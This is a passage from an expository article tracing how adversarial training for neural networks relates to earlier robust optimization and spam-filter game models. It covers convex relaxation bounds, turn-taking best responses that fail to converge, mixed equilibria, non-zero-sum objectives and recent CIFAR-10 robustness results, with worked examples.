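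In tests on CIFAR-10, networks trained with the corrected direction became robust faster early in training. But for networks that use ReLUs with batch normalization, a standard way of rescaling each layer's outputs, projected gradient training still worked better. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

### Inherited or rediscovered

The reference lists show how little of the earlier work the neural-network researchers drew on.

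| Paper | How it finds altered inputs | Earlier robust optimization it cites |
|---|---|---|
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | A full search for the smallest change | None |
| Goodfellow and colleagues, 2014 | One gradient-sign step | None |
| Huang and colleagues, 2015 | The worst change to a linear approximation | None |
| Shaham and colleagues, 2015 | One step uphill | Xu and colleagues on SVMs and the lasso, Bertsimas and colleagues' survey, a 2009 textbook by Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski |
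| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | Many projected steps | Wald, and the same textbook |

None of the five cites Dalvi and colleagues, FDROP, the transformation method of Teo and colleagues, or any prediction game. Mądry and colleagues do list Torkamani's 2016 thesis on robust large-margin methods, but only among recent work on adversarial examples. Researchers may know work they don't cite. Still, the most natural reading is that Goodfellow's and Huang's groups rediscovered the min-max formula while trying to repair networks, and that Shaham's group recognized it as robust optimization. Mądry and colleagues cite both 2015 papers. The earlier work on spam filtering and prediction games seems to have had no direct influence.

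Both literatures consider the worst case for each example, with a separate limit on how much each example can change. The main property lost in the move to neural networks was convexity, but the learner gained a far richer class of classifiers. In *A Fast Saddle-Point Dynamical System Approach to Robust Deep Learning*, Esfandiari, Balu and colleagues (2019) proved that their algorithm converges to the robust optimum if the loss is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the adversary's. For deep networks, where neither condition holds, they gave only experimental evidence. The hinge loss of a linear classifier is not concave in the adversary's change either, but the worst change is still easy to find because the score is linear and the change that lowers it most also raises the loss most.

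Adversarial training also left out the adversary's own costs, which are almost zero for a slight change to a pixel but not for disguising a spam email. Changes to an image are limited instead by the requirement that people still see the same picture, and Mądry and colleagues chose their set of allowed changes for that reason. The simplification was reasonable for images, but it would not suit an attacker who has to keep a sales pitch or a piece of malware working.

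### Duality returns

In *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (2018), Wong and Kolter extended the duality step of the early models to ReLU networks. Finding a network's worst input exactly is too hard, so they solved an easier problem that gives the adversary slightly more power.

Suppose the input to a ReLU lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. Its output $a=\max(0,z)$ follows a bent line. Wong and Kolter let the adversary choose any point in the triangle above that line:

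$$a\ge0,\qquad a\ge z,\qquad a\le\frac{u(z-l)}{u-l}.$$

These constraints are linear, so the adversary's problem becomes a linear program, and any feasible solution of its dual gives an upper bound on the damage.

Take a network with two inputs and the score

$$2.5-\max(0,\,x_1+x_2)-\max(0,\,x_1-x_2).$$

Let the recorded input be $(0,0)$, with label $+1$, and let each coordinate change by up to 0.8. Each ReLU then receives a value between $-1.6$ and 1.6, and its output is at most 0.8 plus half that value. When we add these two limits, $x_2$ cancels, so the outputs sum to at most $x_1+1.6$, which cannot exceed 2.4. The score is therefore at least 0.1, which proves that no allowed change can alter the answer. The lowest score any allowed change can produce is 0.9. Bounding the two ReLUs separately would allow each an output of 1.6 and give a lower bound of $-0.7$ on the score, which is too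 low to prove that the answer cannot change.

With changes of up to 1, the triangle bound falls to $-0.5$, although the true worst score is still 0.5. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean an attack exists. Training against the bound pushes the network toward weights for which the proof succeeds.

Wong and Kolter showed that a network much like the one that computes gradients can evaluate a dual solution, so the bound takes little enough computation to use in training. On MNIST, they trained a classifier with a guaranteed test error below 5.8% for any change of up to 0.1 per pixel. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstood changes of up to 0.3, but only against the attacks they tried. Duality restores the guarantee of the early models, but it overestimates the adversary and leaves the learner's problem nonconvex.

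### When the two players take turns

Adversarial training can be viewed as a game in which the adversary and the learner take turns choosing their best response. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved in *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* that this process may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique pure Nash equilibrium.

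Like their setting, the following example combines robust and non-robust features. A data point with label $+1$ has one strong feature of 1 and 100 weak features of 0.1, and a point with label $-1$ has the same values with the opposite signs. The adversary may change each feature by up to 0.2, which is enough to reverse the signs of the weak ones. The learner sees the adversary's current changes and picks the smallest weights that give every altered point a margin of 1.

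| Round | Features that the learner trains on (strong, weak) | Weight on the strong feature | Weight on each weak feature | Margin after the adversary's next reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | −0.10 |
| 2 | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.49 | −0.06 | −1.44 |
| 3 | 0.8, 0.3 | 0.08 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.8, −0.1 | 0.49 | −0.06 | −1.44 |

From then on, rounds 2 and 3 alternate. Whenever the learner relies on the weak features in one direction, the adversary reverses them, and every classifier in the sequence misclassifies every altered example. At the equilibrium, the adversary sets the weak features to zero. The learner ignores them, gives the strong feature a weight of 1.25, and has a margin of 1 whatever the adversary does. The spammers Dalvi and colleagues described, who kept adding and dropping innocent words, produced much the same cycle.

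The result applies to full best replies, where each player fully optimizes against the other's current choice. Projected gradient training instead moves the weights only slightly before the adversary chooses again, and for a linear classifier, small steps of decreasing size reach the min-max solution. But Balcan and colleagues report experiments in which adversarial training fails to converge, so the concern extends beyond full best replies.

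Mądry and colleagues call their objective a saddle point problem, which suggests an equilibrium, but a min-max solution need not be one. Suppose the learner has two networks, and the attacker has one change to an image that fools only the first and another that fools only the second. Whichever side commits to a single choice first always loses. If each side instead chooses by flipping a coin, the network errs half the time, whoever commits first.

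Meunier and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that the order of moves no longer matters if both sides may randomize, and that approximate equilibria then always exist. They also gave algorithms for training a mixture of classifiers. As with Vorobeychik and Li's pair of spam filters, randomizing helps only if the attacker can't find one change that fools every classifier in the mixture and can't see which one will handle the input.

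### Two objectives again

Brückner and Scheffer gave the two players separate objectives because a spammer wants to make money, not to make the filter fail. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) also separate the objectives, but because they blame the zero-sum form for disappointing robustness and for robust overfitting. In robust overfitting, accuracy on attacked test images starts to fall while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising.

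Their argument turns on the difference between mistakes and the loss that stands in for them. In the zero-sum version the attacker maximizes the same smooth loss that the learner minimizes, but a higher loss doesn't always mean a mistake. Suppose a network has three classes, the first one is correct, and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives it:

| Change | Probabilities of the three classes | Loss | Answer |
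|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.92 | Right |
| B | 0.45, 0.55, 0.00 | 0.80 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximizes the loss can choose a change that does not fool the network, and training against that change does not address another one that does. Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximize the margin by which some wrong class outscores the right one, while the learner still minimizes the smooth loss. The attacker can do this by targeting each wrong class separately and keeping the most successful change, which takes nine searches per image when there are ten classes.

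The problem doesn't arise with two classes. The logistic and hinge losses never fall as the margin falls, so the lowest margin also gives the highest loss. The early models dealt almost entirely with two classes, so this objection doesn't apply to their zero-sum versions. Brückner and Scheffer's objection, about what real opponents want, still applies to both.

### How robust the networks have become

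Mądry and colleagues called their 45.8% on CIFAR-10 "far from satisfactory". Seven years later, in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% under the same limit on changes to each pixel, against AutoAttack, a standard combination of several strong attacks. They did this by studying how robustness grows with network size and with the amount and quality of training data, including synthetic images. Their result is still well below the accuracy of ordinary networks on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, nearly all of which those networks classify correctly.

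They predict that robustness will level off at about 90% however much larger the networks grow. In a small test, they estimated that people's accuracy on the attacked images would level off near the same point, because some of the images no longer match their labels. Globerson and Roweis had seen the same problem when their worst deletions made a five look something like a three. The limit of 8 on the change to each pixel was meant to allow only harmless changes, but for some images it allows changes that alter the right answer, and no training method can recover the original label from such an image.
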